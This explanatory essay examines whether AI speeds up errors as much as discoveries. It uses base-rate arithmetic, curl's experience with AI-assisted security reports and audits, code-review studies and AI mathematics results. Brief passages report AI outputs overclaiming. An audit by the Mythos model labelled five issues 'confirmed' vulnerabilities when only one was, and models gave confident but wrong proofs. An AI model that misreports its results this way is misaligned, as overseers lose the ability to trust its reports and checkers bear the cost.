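# Does AI Speed Up Discoveries and Errors Alike? How People Check What AI Produces

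## How more ideas can mean more discoveries, more errors, or both

Science, mathematics and software engineering all depend on people proposing things, such as explanations, proofs, drug molecules or repairs to a program, and on people checking whether those proposals are any good. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and produce text, code or proofs on request, have made proposing much easier. Checking still takes expert time, and in many fields it also takes a laboratory and months of waiting. In *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, Cory-Wright argues that AI can now propose more hypotheses than laboratories, clinical trials and peer review can comfortably absorb, so plausible but untested results may overwhelm real progress. He also co-wrote *The Need for Verification in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) with Cornelio and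 three others.

A faster flow of AI proposals may bring more useful results, more mistakes and wasted effort, or both. The outcome depends on how many proposals there are, what share of them is good, and how well and how fast people can check them.

Suppose a small food laboratory wants a plant extract that keeps bread from going mouldy, and its staff list 100 extracts to try. Drawing up the list is generation, and each extract is a candidate, meaning something proposed but not yet checked. Verification, or checking, means finding out whether a candidate is correct and worth having. Here the staff bake each extract into a few loaves, leave them on a shelf for two weeks and count the spots of mould. If ten of the 100 extracts really do slow mould, the base rate, meaning the share of candidates that are good before anyone checks them, is 10 percent, though the staff do not know this.

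A useless extract may pass the test because its loaves happened to be dry, which is a false acceptance. A good extract may fail the test, or never be tested because the money runs out, and either is a missed discovery. If the firm then spends a year developing the useless extract, it has followed a dead end, a candidate that someone spends resources pursuing but that yields nothing useful. The laboratory's checking capacity depends on its ovens, shelves and staff hours, while elsewhere it may depend on expert hours or reviewers. The staff can get only one figure directly from their records, the confirmed rate, which is the share of submitted candidates that checkers accept as real.

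### The arithmetic

Write N for the number of candidates and p for the base rate. Let s be the share of good candidates that pass the check, and f the share of bad ones that pass. On average, then:

accepted discoveries = N × p × s

false acceptances = N × (1 − p) × f

Divide the first line by the second and N cancels:

discoveries ÷ errors = (p × s) ÷ ((1 − p) × f)

A longer list therefore changes the mix of right and wrong results only if it also changes p, s or f. The table shows what happens when an LLM extends the bread laboratory's list from 100 extracts to 1,000, with s set at 0.8 and f at 0.05 for a careful test.

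| Situation | Checked | p | s | f | Discoveries | Errors | Good share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 100 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| Long list, same quality | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Long list, weaker candidates | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 32 | 48 | 40% |
| Long list, hasty test | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 60 | 135 | 31% |
| Long weak list, random 100 checked | 100 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 40% |
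| Long weak list, ranked, top 100 checked | 100 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 80% |

Discoveries and errors increase at the same rate only when a longer list of ideas has the same share of correct ones as a shorter list, and the laboratory tests every idea with the same care. A list ten times as long then produces ten times as many of both, and requires ten times as much laboratory work. *Kosmos* (2025), a paper from the company Edison Scientific about its AI system for data-driven research, reports something close to this. The system runs for up to 12 hours in cycles of data analysis, literature search and hypothesis generation, and collaborators reported that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the number of cycles. That is what we would expect if the share of correct ideas stayed the same throughout a run. But this is the developer's own account, and the tests stopped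 at 20 cycles.

People tend to write down their best guesses first, so the next 900 will probably be worse and lower the base rate. With p at 0.04, the laboratory gets four times as many discoveries as it would from the short list and more than ten times as many errors. With this test, errors outnumber discoveries once the base rate drops below about 6 percent. The long list adds 24 discoveries and 43.5 errors, so, leaving aside the cost of testing, the laboratory is still better off if a discovery is worth more than about 1.8 times the damage that an error does. That could easily be true for bread, but it is much less obvious for a medicine.

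Rushing the test does harm that may not show up in the laboratory's records. When the staff rush, s falls to 0.6 and f rises to 0.15, and they accept 195 of 1,000 candidates instead of the 125 they would have accepted with the careful test. The confirmed rate rises from 12.5 to 19.5 percent, but the share of accepted extracts that work drops by half. So a rising confirmed rate doesn't prove that the candidates are better unless the standard of checking has stayed the same.

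When a person does the checking, AI may also affect s and f by changing that person's habits. Over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong AI output that one could and should have caught, raises f. Cognitive offloading means letting a tool do reasoning that one would otherwise do oneself. Over time it may lead to deskilling, which means losing or never acquiring an ability because a tool does the work. Some tools lower f instead. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, which brings f close to zero for the narrow question of whether each step follows.

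The worst outcome in the table comes from a shortage of checking capacity. If the laboratory can still test only 100 extracts and picks them at random from the long weak list, it makes fewer discoveries and slightly more errors than it did before using the LLM, so it is worse off however it values discoveries. Of the 40 good extracts on the list, 36 are never tested. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) starts from this problem: candidates can arrive faster than experts can review them, valid ones are rare in hard problems, and a mistaken rejection may lose an important discovery.

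The staff don't have to choose at random, though. Suppose they rank the 1,000 extracts by some easily measured sign of promise, such as chemical similarity to known preservatives, and test the top 100. If that group includes ten of the 40 good extracts, two and a half times as many as chance would give, the laboratory gets 8 discoveries and 4.5 errors, the same as with the short list. If it includes 20 of them, the laboratory gets 16 discoveries and 4 errors, which is twice the discoveries for the same number of loaves. Economists model this kind of ranking as prioritised search. It works only as well as the sign used to rank the candidates, and a fluent description can make that sign less reliable by making a bad candidate look promising.

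### Ideas in excess of the means to test them

Economists studied the limits on processing new ideas long before LLMs. Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to produce new ones. He concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by the ability to generate ideas than by the ability to process an abundance of them into usable form.

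The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* uses illustrative numbers to show how ideas can outgrow the capacity to test them. One hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs, and if 1 percent of those pairs are viable, testing them all adds 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untried pairs, which yield about 61 more. Growth looks modest for several rounds and then accelerates sharply. If each test cost $1 million, an American economy that spent its entire 2020 output on research could run 21 million tests a year. That would easily cover the 1.6 million untried pairs in round five but fall far short of the 153 million in round six. From then on, progress depends on how much testing society can pay for, not on the supply of ideas.

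Steady growth in this account requires the viable share of combinations (p) to stay constant, and nothing guarantees that it will. Growth can stop if combinations get harder to make work, or accelerate without limit if they get easier. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, also points out that once testing is the limit in Weitzman's model, combinations play essentially no formal role in setting the growth rate. He finds this disappointing in a theory about combinations. He also repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof, who wondered whether most possible combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream".

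Jones drops the division into viable and useless ideas. Each idea has some level of productivity, and people use only the best one they have evaluated. If the draws are independent, the Kth idea has a 1/K chance of beating all earlier ones. So if "good" means "better than what we already have", the base rate in the arithmetic above falls as the list grows. On average, the first 100 ideas produce about 5.2 improvements on the best so far, and the next 900 produce only about 2.3 more. The drop would be smaller in a field with many separate problems to solve, and a generator that learns from earlier results does not draw at random. Still, p could fall even if the generator does not get any worse.

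Jones recovers steady growth by letting researchers evaluate an explosively growing number of combinations. The *psychohistory* essay points out that this requires people to first sort through the possibilities for free, then spend money only on the promising ones. If the sorting also uses resources, progress slows. Both models therefore depend a good deal on how many resources it takes to tell a promising candidate from a hopeless one.

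### Low base rates and false findings

The best-known use of the same formulas comes from medicine. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005), the candidates are possible relationships, such as one between a gene and a disease, and the check is a test of statistical significance. The test's power, its chance of detecting a real relationship, corresponds to s, and the significance threshold, usually 5 percent, corresponds to f. The paper expresses the base rate as odds, R, the ratio of true relationships to absent ones among those a field tests. A positive finding is more likely true than false only if power × R exceeds the threshold. The number of relationships tested drops out of this condition, as N does above.

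*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) gives a simpler formula, in which the odds after a study equal the odds before it multiplied by s/f. The careful bread test multiplies the odds by 16, and the hasty test by only 4. With the careful test, odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9, so most of the results are good, while odds of 1 to 24 become 16 to 24.

Ioannidis gives the example of a search through 100,000 gene variants for links to schizophrenia, of which perhaps ten are real. A study with 60 percent power would find six of the ten and would also flag about 5,000 unrelated variants. A variant that barely passes the threshold is 12 times more likely to be linked to the disease than it was before the study, but the probability is still only about 0.12 percent. Ioannidis then adds bias, where researchers report a positive result from an analysis that should have been negative, by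 reporting selectively or by choosing afterward which patients to count. If this happens in 10 percent of such analyses, the probability drops to 0.044 percent, because the bias adds a few true variants and many more false ones.

He also considers ten teams who test the same question while readers notice only the team that succeeds. Ten independent tries at a 5 percent threshold give a useless candidate a 40 percent chance of passing at least once. The same calculation applies to anyone who has a machine generate new versions of an analysis until one passes. At a base rate of 10 percent, giving each of the bread laboratory's 1,000 extracts ten tries would yield about 100 discoveries and 361 errors, even though the threshold is still 5 percent.

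The formula is sound, but the title's claim about "most" findings depends on assumptions about base rates and bias, and the critics have a point here. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objected that nobody knows in advance how probable a hypothesis is, since that is what research sets out to learn. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect. But they called the proof partly circular, because the model discounts the evidence from studies so heavily that hardly any could reach even odds. Ioannidis (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that the probability of a finding being true ranges from 0.1 to 85 percent in his examples, depending on the type of research, and that even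 without bias it is probably below one half for most findings from small or non-randomised studies. That estimate also depends on assumed base rates. The argument is strongest as a warning about searches that test a great many unselected candidates, and LLMs make such searches easy.

Checking again helps a great deal, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, argued in response. From the long list of weaker extracts, the laboratory accepted 32 good ones and 48 bad ones. Carefully testing those 80 again leaves about 26 good and 2.4 bad, and requires 8 percent more baking. The gain depends on the second test being independent of the first. If the same dry oven distorts both tests, repeating the test helps very little.

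### Whether checking stays expensive

Weitzman's model includes a cost of testing ideas but leaves out how that cost changes relative to the cost of having them. This comparison is central to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026). In its model, the cost of automating a task equals the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it falls as either of these grows. The cost of verifying the result equals the value of an expert's time multiplied by the delay before the truth comes out, divided by the expert's experience. This second formula does not include computing power. The delay can range from milliseconds for a programmer who makes a compiler error to years for an investor in a new company.

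From these two costs they define a "measurability gap": the share of tasks that machines can do more cheaply than people, minus the share whose results people can afford to verify. They expect the gap to widen as computing gets cheaper, making human checking the scarce resource. They also expect firms to deploy unverified work when verification costs too much, because the firm keeps the gain while others bear part of the risk. As evidence, they note that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. This fits their argument, but these products may also have spread first because they were what AI systems did well early on.

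The main assumption is that the cost of verification will keep depending on human time and slowly built experience. But checking may get cheaper too, as Catalini and colleagues partly accept. They expect tools to condense what an AI system has done into signals that an expert can take in quickly, and AI-assisted practice to train experts faster. They also warn that experts' pay may rise faster than their speed, and that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI whose work it checks. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) applies their argument to peer review and likewise finds that cheaper production can reduce verified knowledge and that better verification technology eases the problem.

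The model's definition of verification is also a problem. Once a check becomes measurable, as with a unit test (a small program that automatically tests one piece of software), the model counts it as execution instead. Verification then covers only the checks that nobody has yet managed to automate, so it is not very surprising that it is slow and expensive. Its scarcity is weak evidence about how much checking, in the ordinary sense, machines could take over, and that question has to be settled field by field.

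The results also depend on how checking improves. If the bread laboratory's test became ten times cheaper but no more accurate, the staff could test all 1,000 weak extracts instead of a random hundred. They would make 32 discoveries instead of 3.2, but they would also make 48 errors, so the ratio of discoveries to errors would be just as poor. Testing all 1,000 with a test that caught every good extract but still passed 5 percent of the bad ones would give 40 discoveries and 48 errors. If the test caught the usual 80 percent of good extracts but passed only 1 percent of the bad ones, the staff would get 32 discoveries and about 10 errors.

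## Software: bug reports to curl and code waiting for review

The program curl moves files and other data between computers over the internet. People can run it by typing a command, and programmers can build the same code into their own products through a library called libcurl. The source code is open, so anyone can read it and propose changes, but a small group of maintainers decides which to accept. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he counts 176,000 lines of code and more than twenty billion installations, in products including phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. He also publishes how many bug reports the project receives and how many are correct.

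A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could exploit, for example to read someone's password or take over a computer. An ordinary bug makes the program misbehave without giving an attacker anything useful. People who think they have found a vulnerability in curl report it privately to the maintainers, who can then fix it before attackers learn of it. Each report is a candidate, and only real vulnerabilities count towards the confirmed rate.

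Some projects also run a bug bounty, which pays people for valid reports. curl ran one from April 2019 to January 2026 through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports. It paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium-severity one and almost $5,000 for a high-severity one (Stenberg, 2024, *curl bug-bounty stats*).

### What it takes to check a report

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl's seven-member security team handles a new report. Someone on the team usually answers within the hour. The team then checks whether the claim is true, which can take from hours to several days. They read the code in question, look up what the relevant internet protocol requires, ask the reporter questions, and run any sample program included with the report to see whether it triggers the fault.

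A bug report can describe the program's behaviour correctly and still be wrong about the danger. In late 2025 many reporters complained of "CRLF injection", in which someone inserts line breaks into a request to add their own instructions. Stenberg explained in his weekly email of 2 January 2026 that only the person running curl could insert these line breaks. To refute such a report, the team has to know who controls each input and what the documentation promises, which they may not be able to learn from the code alone.

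If the claim is correct, the team then agrees on a severity with the reporter, writes a fix, works out which earlier change introduced the flaw, and writes a public advisory. They also give the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. About a week before the release, they warn the people who maintain open-source operating systems. So a correct report can easily take the team more time than an incorrect one.

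In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that each report occupies three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 working hours in total. He works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for it. He had noted in 2024 that obvious rubbish takes a few minutes to dismiss. Long, well-written reports that are wrong take longer, and LLMs are very good at writing them.

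### The flood of 2025

From April 2019 to October 2024, the curl project received 477 reports. The maintainers confirmed 73 of them as vulnerabilities, or 15.4 percent by Stenberg's count. Another 92 described ordinary bugs, and 311 described neither. The project received about one report of a real vulnerability a month, and some six other reports for each one. Stenberg called the bounty an astounding success.

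The number of reports then more than doubled, from 86 in 2024 to 181 in 2025. In his weekly email of 28 November 2025, Stenberg put the share of reports confirmed at almost 13 percent for 2024 and below 6 percent for 2025 so far. He later put the 2025 figure below 5 percent in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The flow of reports did not slow over Christmas and new year, which Stenberg called possibly the most intense period of the year.

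Stenberg blamed "AI slop", meaning unchecked text produced by an LLM. The published counts support him only in part. By late November the team had labelled 28 of the 2025 reports as slop, up from six in 2024, so slop accounted for 22 of the 54 additional reports. Stenberg said he counted conservatively. He suspected that many of the other bad reports also relied on an AI's faulty conclusions, because he couldn't otherwise explain why security researchers had become so much worse in a year. This is plausible, but he inferred it from the timing. A bounty also attracts people hoping for easy money, whether or not they use an LLM.

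### More reports and better ones in 2026

The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. In February the project took reports through GitHub, the website that hosts its code, and on 1 March it went back to HackerOne without the reward. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg said that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that the share confirmed had returned to 15 or 16 percent. A larger share of the unconfirmed reports also described a real bug. Almost every reporter now seemed to use AI, judging by the wording and by the very detailed duplicates that different people sent in.

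When a reader asked what the project had done differently, Stenberg, who posts as bagder (2026), replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". That isn't quite true, since the project had removed the reward a month before. People who wanted money may have left, which alone would have raised the base rate but wouldn't explain why the number of reports doubled. Stenberg also asked other projects on social media, and people from more than 25 of them, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend. He said himself that the poll was unscientific, but these projects can hardly all have dropped a reward in the same month, so better tools are the more likely explanation.

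As in the bread example, a confirmed rate can also rise because the checkers have become careless. Nobody has independently audited the curl team's decisions, so this can't be ruled out. The limited evidence suggests that the team remained strict. In April they confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then withdrew it because it was just a bug, as Stenberg told his mailing list.

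By late May the project was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the effect on the people checking them. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on the reports, his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time, and he worried about his colleagues. He wrote that the team could have ignored the reports but felt responsible for software that so many people rely on. More of the work was now worth doing than in 2025, when the complaint had been about wasted time, but there was too much of it.

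The maintainers stopped accepting reports for the month of July. In the first week after they reopened, Stenberg counted seven reports, including one confirmed low-severity vulnerability, rather than the flood the team had feared. The quiet lasted a few weeks. By 5 September, Stenberg reported a long queue again, mostly from Aisle, which makes an AI code analyser. In early October, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), he announced that the 14 October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities. One was high-severity, the first since October 2023, so the team had brought the release forward by a few weeks.

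### Counting the real and the unfounded reports

The table's approximate yearly counts are calculated from Stenberg's totals and percentages. It uses confirmation rates of 13 percent for 2024, 5 percent for 2025 and 15.5 percent for 2026, and assumes that 2026 as a whole will bring twice as many reports as 2025. The split between ordinary bugs and unfounded reports is a guess based on the 2019–2024 average, when 19.4 percent were bugs. Stenberg says the share of bugs has risen in 2026, so the row for that year gives limits instead of estimates.

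| Year | Reports | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 86 | 11 | 17 | 58 |
| 2025 | 181 | 9 | 35 | 137 |
| 2026 (projected) | 362 | 56 | over 70 | under 236 |

In 2025 curl received 95 more reports than the year before, but found about two fewer vulnerabilities. About 80 of the additional reports described no bug. The true figure is probably higher, because report quality fell that year and the share of reports describing ordinary bugs may well have fallen too. The number of reports (N) doubled while the share that identified a vulnerability (p) fell by more than half, so the extra reports added review work with almost no benefit.

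The year 2026 is harder to sum up because the result depends on what counts as an error. Every report claimed a vulnerability. About 306 of the claims in the 2026 row are wrong, compared with 172 in 2025, so both discoveries and mistakes increased. But a larger share of the wrong claims described a real bug that the maintainers could fix. Stenberg called the rise in that share significant but gave no number. If the share of ordinary bugs doubled from its old average, about 166 reports identified no real bug, not many more than the 137 in 2025. If it hardly rose, well over 200 reports identified none.

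The published lists of vulnerabilities provide a rough check. In *A curl 2025 review* (2025), Stenberg counted nine CVEs published that year, the same number as in the table. The match is partly luck, since some of the nine may have been reported in 2024, and six more vulnerabilities were waiting for the January release. Even if the team had confirmed 15 of the 181 reports, the rate would have been only 8 percent.

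For 2026 the estimate is clearly too low. The project had published about 18 CVEs by late May and had another 18 pending on 12 June. It announced ten in September and 22 for October, for a total of about 68. Reports may have come in faster than the table assumes, or a larger share may have been correct. Some of the difference may also come from audits whose results reached the maintainers as lists instead of separate reports. If all 68 vulnerabilities came from the 362 reports, about 19 percent of the reports would have been confirmed.

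The team read about eight reports for every vulnerability they found in 2024, about 20 in 2025, and six or seven in 2026. By this measure checking became efficient again in 2026, but the number of reports doubled. Seven reports a week, at 1.5 to 12 hours each, take between 10 and 84 hours, not counting the time needed to fix confirmed vulnerabilities and write advisories. With 15 percent of reports confirmed, the workload was comfortable at 86 reports a year but exhausting at four times as many.

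Nearly all of curl's vulnerabilities in recent years have been of low or medium severity, and the flaw fixed in October was only the third rated high since 2021. Fixing each one still helps, because attackers can run the same tools on the same code.

### AI audits of the same code

It is easier to see how often a tool is right from an audit than from individual bug reports. In an audit, someone runs the tool over the whole program and gives the maintainers a list of what it found, whereas each bug report comes from someone who chose to send it.

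In May 2025 Stenberg wrote, in a post that Willison reproduced on his blog, that the project had still not seen a valid security report made with AI help. Five months later the maintainers finished working through 809 possible problems listed by Aisle and another AI analyser, ZeroPath. Stenberg told his mailing list that about 15 percent were real, so the team fixed roughly 120 and discarded almost 700. He was pleased and kept working with the people who had sent the lists, though a confirmed rate of 5 percent had made him furious. The two rates aren't fairly comparable, because the 15 percent includes ordinary bugs. The team could probably also go through a list when it suited them, whereas each private report is presented as an emergency.

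Anthropic, an AI company, at first released its Mythos model only to selected organisations because it considered the model dangerously good at finding security flaws. Somebody with access ran it on curl's code and sent Stenberg the results in May 2026. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, the security team concluded that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others were behaviour already described in the documentation, and one was an ordinary bug.

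The same report also described about twenty bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. So Mythos usually identified real problems in the code but was usually wrong when it called them security flaws. As with the injection reports, whether a bug is a security flaw depends on what the program is supposed to guarantee its users. The report's "confirmed" label meant only that the model was confident, and the maintainers still had to do all the checking.

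Stenberg concluded that the excitement around Mythos was "primarily marketing", since he saw no sign that it found more or deeper problems than earlier tools. That is a fair conclusion about curl but a weaker one about the model in general, and he conceded that it might do better on other code. The earlier tools had already led to two to three hundred fixes in the preceding eight to ten months, so Mythos was looking for problems they had missed. He was also judging it on a single scan that someone else ran.

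Another audit soon afterwards had a similar result. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week auditing curl with OpenAI, presumably using its models, and reported 22 issues. When Stenberg wrote about the audit on 12 June, one of them was a confirmed vulnerability. In early September, when most of the queue came from Aisle, Stenberg already knew that some of the waiting issues were real vulnerabilities, but he didn't say how many.

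These figures can't reliably rank the tools, because the tools ran on different versions of the code, after different amounts of cleanup, and the people running them may have discarded some findings before sending the list. Still, the change is large, from 15 percent real problems in October 2025 to barely any false positives among the twenty or so bugs that Mythos listed in May 2026. It happened while the easy bugs were disappearing, which should have made the later task harder. It is unclear whether the supply of bugs will run out. Some people expect discoveries to level off within a few years, as they did with fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program random input until it fails. But developers add new flaws along with new features, and the tools are still improving.

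### What Stenberg tried

HackerOne already had a deterrent when the flood of reports began, because reporters lose reputation if a project rejects their report. Experienced users care about their reputation, but new ones can open another account the following week, so the deterrent had little effect.

In May 2025 Stenberg began requiring reporters to say whether they had used AI, and warned that anyone who said yes would face further questions to prove that a thinking person was involved. He also began banning people as soon as they submitted slop. Neither measure reduced the volume. The question relies on honest answers, and bans have the same weakness as reputation. In July he called the bans "rather toothless", and said that for every person who left there seemed to be a thousand more.

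Public shaming did not visibly help either. The project publishes its HackerOne reports after closing them, including the wrong ones, and Stenberg published a list of the worst, which had 21 entries by mid-July. Submissions averaged about two a week in the first half of 2025 and three or four by September. Other people found the list useful as a source of examples. Stenberg observed that many of the reporters believed they were helping, and a person who trusts the AI's answer has no reason to expect embarrassment. He also considered charging a fee for each submission but thought it too hostile for an open project.

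Removing the reward looks like the most effective measure. Within two weeks Stenberg saw fewer reports, though some slop still arrived. At the end of February, in *curl security moves again* (2026), he wrote that the inflow had fallen substantially. He acknowledged at the time that some of the decline may have come from people not knowing where to send their reports, because the project had moved to GitHub on the day the reward ended. By April the volume was higher than at any time under the bounty. He had worried that skilled researchers would leave along with those who were only after the money. Perhaps some did, but the number of confirmed vulnerabilities rose even without payment.

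The pause in July was different because it applied to good and bad reports alike. *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the project would ignore every vulnerability report until 3 August, except those from customers with a paid support contract. The project also delayed its next release by two weeks. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relief within days and finally reviewed proposed changes that had been waiting while security reports took up their time.

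The pause risked leaving real flaws unrepaired for longer. At one report a day and a confirmed rate of 15 percent, the project would have learned of about five vulnerabilities in July. It's unclear what became of them. Only seven reports came in during the first week of August, so most people had evidently not saved theirs up. Perhaps they turned to other projects, where Stenberg says the flood of reports continued, or lost interest. He knew of no attack resulting from the pause but admitted it was too early to be sure.

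Only the pause clearly gave the maintainers time back, and none of these measures accounts for the better reports of 2026. That improvement seems to have come from the reporters' tools. This is good for curl, but it also means the project had little control over the quality of the reports it received.

### Code review in firms

In a company, the candidates are more often changes to the firm's own code. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, and a colleague reviews it and either merges it into the shared code or sends it back. If a merged change causes trouble, the team can revert, or undo, it. AI tools can write the change in minutes, but the colleague still has to review it.

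A 2026 study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers whose pull requests rose to 2.09 times the baseline. The share that reviewers merged stayed flat, and so did the share that teams later reverted. This looks like the row in the bread table where a longer list has the same quality as the short one. Suppose a team used to submit 100 pull requests a month, merge 80 and revert 2 percent of those. At 2.09 times the volume, it would merge about 167 and revert about 3.3 instead of 1.6, so both useful changes and known failures would roughly double.

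A flat revert rate is good evidence that AI-written changes don't often break the product outright. If they did, users would complain within hours, teams would undo the changes, and the rate would climb. It is much weaker evidence about mistakes that nobody has noticed. The revert rate is the share of merged changes that are bad, multiplied by the share of bad changes that somebody notices and undoes. A rate of 2 percent could mean that 4 percent of changes are bad and the team undoes half of them, or that 8 percent are bad and the team undoes a quarter. If the team in the example moved from the first situation to the second, the bad changes left in its product each month would rise from 1.6 to 10, while the revert rate stayed the same.

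Such a shift could happen if reviewers had twice as much to read in the same hours. The flat merge rate does not rule it out, because a hurried reviewer may approve the same share of changes as a careful one. Teams also repair many mistakes with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The curl maintainers do this with vulnerabilities, so a count of reverts would probably miss most of the flaws they found in 2026. A better measure would trace each repair back to the change that caused the problem. The curl maintainers already do this for vulnerabilities in their advisories. A firm could do the same for its serious bugs, then compare changes made with and without AI.

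Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, developers were doing more than twice as much coding per release as before. Review and testing may be holding back releases, as one would expect if checking capacity grew more slowly than the supply of code. Some of the extra activity may also be worth little, for instance if developers now split the same work into more pieces or start projects they never finish.

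Releases are a crude measure of useful work, however. In 2025 curl's developers made more than 3,400 changes, 40 percent more than in any earlier year, but put out eight releases, which was about average. The release count doesn't reflect the additional work, even though one of those releases contained nearly 450 bug fixes, a record, and several hundred of the year's fixes came from the AI analysers' findings. Downloads are an even weaker measure, because fewer bugs are rarely a reason to reinstall a program, and a new program has to compete for users who already have something that works. The lack of additional downloads is therefore better evidence that AI has not yet produced much new software that people want than that the additional code is bad.

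## Mathematics: proofs by AI and who checks them

In principle, a reader can check every step of a proof before anyone relies on the result, because each step either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. Software teams, by contrast, discover many of their mistakes only after people have used the program for a while. Computers can now check the steps of a proof almost perfectly, so mathematics is a good place to see what people still have to judge.

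### What Lean checks

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary prose with formulas and skip the steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a formal proof includes every step. The author first states the theorem in the notation of Lean, a proof-checking program, using definitions from Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics, or adding new ones. The author then writes the proof, and Lean converts it into a long chain of elementary steps. Whether a person or an LLM wrote the proof, a small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules, and Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Authors can leave a gap by typing "sorry", but Lean reports it. Lean can also list the assumptions behind a finished theorem.

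A proof that passes has almost certainly established the formal statement, but the formal statement may not be the theorem that people care about. The twin prime conjecture is that for every number N, there is a prime p such that p is larger than N and p + 2 is also prime. Suppose somebody instead writes that for every N there is a prime p such that, if p is larger than N, then p + 2 is prime. The prime p = 3 satisfies this second version for every N. When N is below 3, the statement requires 5 to be prime, which it is. When N is 3 or more, 3 isn't larger than N, so the statement requires nothing further. Lean would accept this proof, and a reader who skimmed the statement might think the twin prime conjecture had been proved.

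Lean also can't check whether a result is new. If an LLM copies an argument from an old paper and translates it correctly, the proof passes. Passing also doesn't make a result worth having. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026), a Washington Post report on how mathematicians are responding to AI, quotes Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams on this point. She gave the example of a geologist who asks for the average colour of a rock on earth, which is probably not an interesting question.

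### Old solutions presented as new

The first public embarrassment was over whether results were new. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand conjectures, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website that records which are still open. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University thought problem 339 looked too easy to have stayed open so long. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper with the solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he and Mark Sellke, who was on leave at OpenAI, then used it to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

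Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found existing papers that he personally didn't know about. Weil deleted the post (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The proofs themselves were fine, and finding them was useful. By February 2026, according to a page started by the mathematician Terence Tao, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to solved status, mostly through literature search. In at least two cases, an LLM had built a valid and original proof with little human help. The false claim was about who had solved the problems first, so formal proofs of all ten October results would not have prevented it. Better searching would have, and LLMs are good at that kind of searching.

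### First Proof, February 2026

Problems whose solutions are unpublished avoid this confusion. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posted ten such problems from eleven mathematicians' unfinished papers on 5 February and kept the answers encrypted. Most were lemmas, small theorems used to prove a larger one. Anyone could try them with any AI system for about a week.

The organisers had tested publicly available models themselves. The models produced confident proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. The models' confidence therefore did not help identify the correct proofs. A nearly identical proof of one of those two problems already existed. For another problem, an archived web page contained a sketch of the proof, but the models still failed to complete it.

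The AI companies did better with systems that the public couldn't use. OpenAI's chief scientist said that six of its ten solutions had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* later put the number that appeared correct at five. OpenAI acknowledged that its process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation and that, for some problems, people had chosen the best of a few attempts, so the five are partly a result of human checking.

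Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, which pairs a program that writes proofs with another that checks them for flaws, using ordinary language, and sends them back for revision. The company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) credits Aletheia with six solutions, the best result of the round. Google DeepMind said that no human had intervened, but nobody outside the company could verify this, and experts disagreed about whether one of the six was valid. Together the two companies' systems solved perhaps eight of the ten problems at least partially. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who was not involved, said that the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

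The organisers had planned an experiment without funding or formal grading. According to a later report by the Harvard Mathematics Department, they soon found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check. They decided to hold a second round with proper refereeing.

### The refereed rounds

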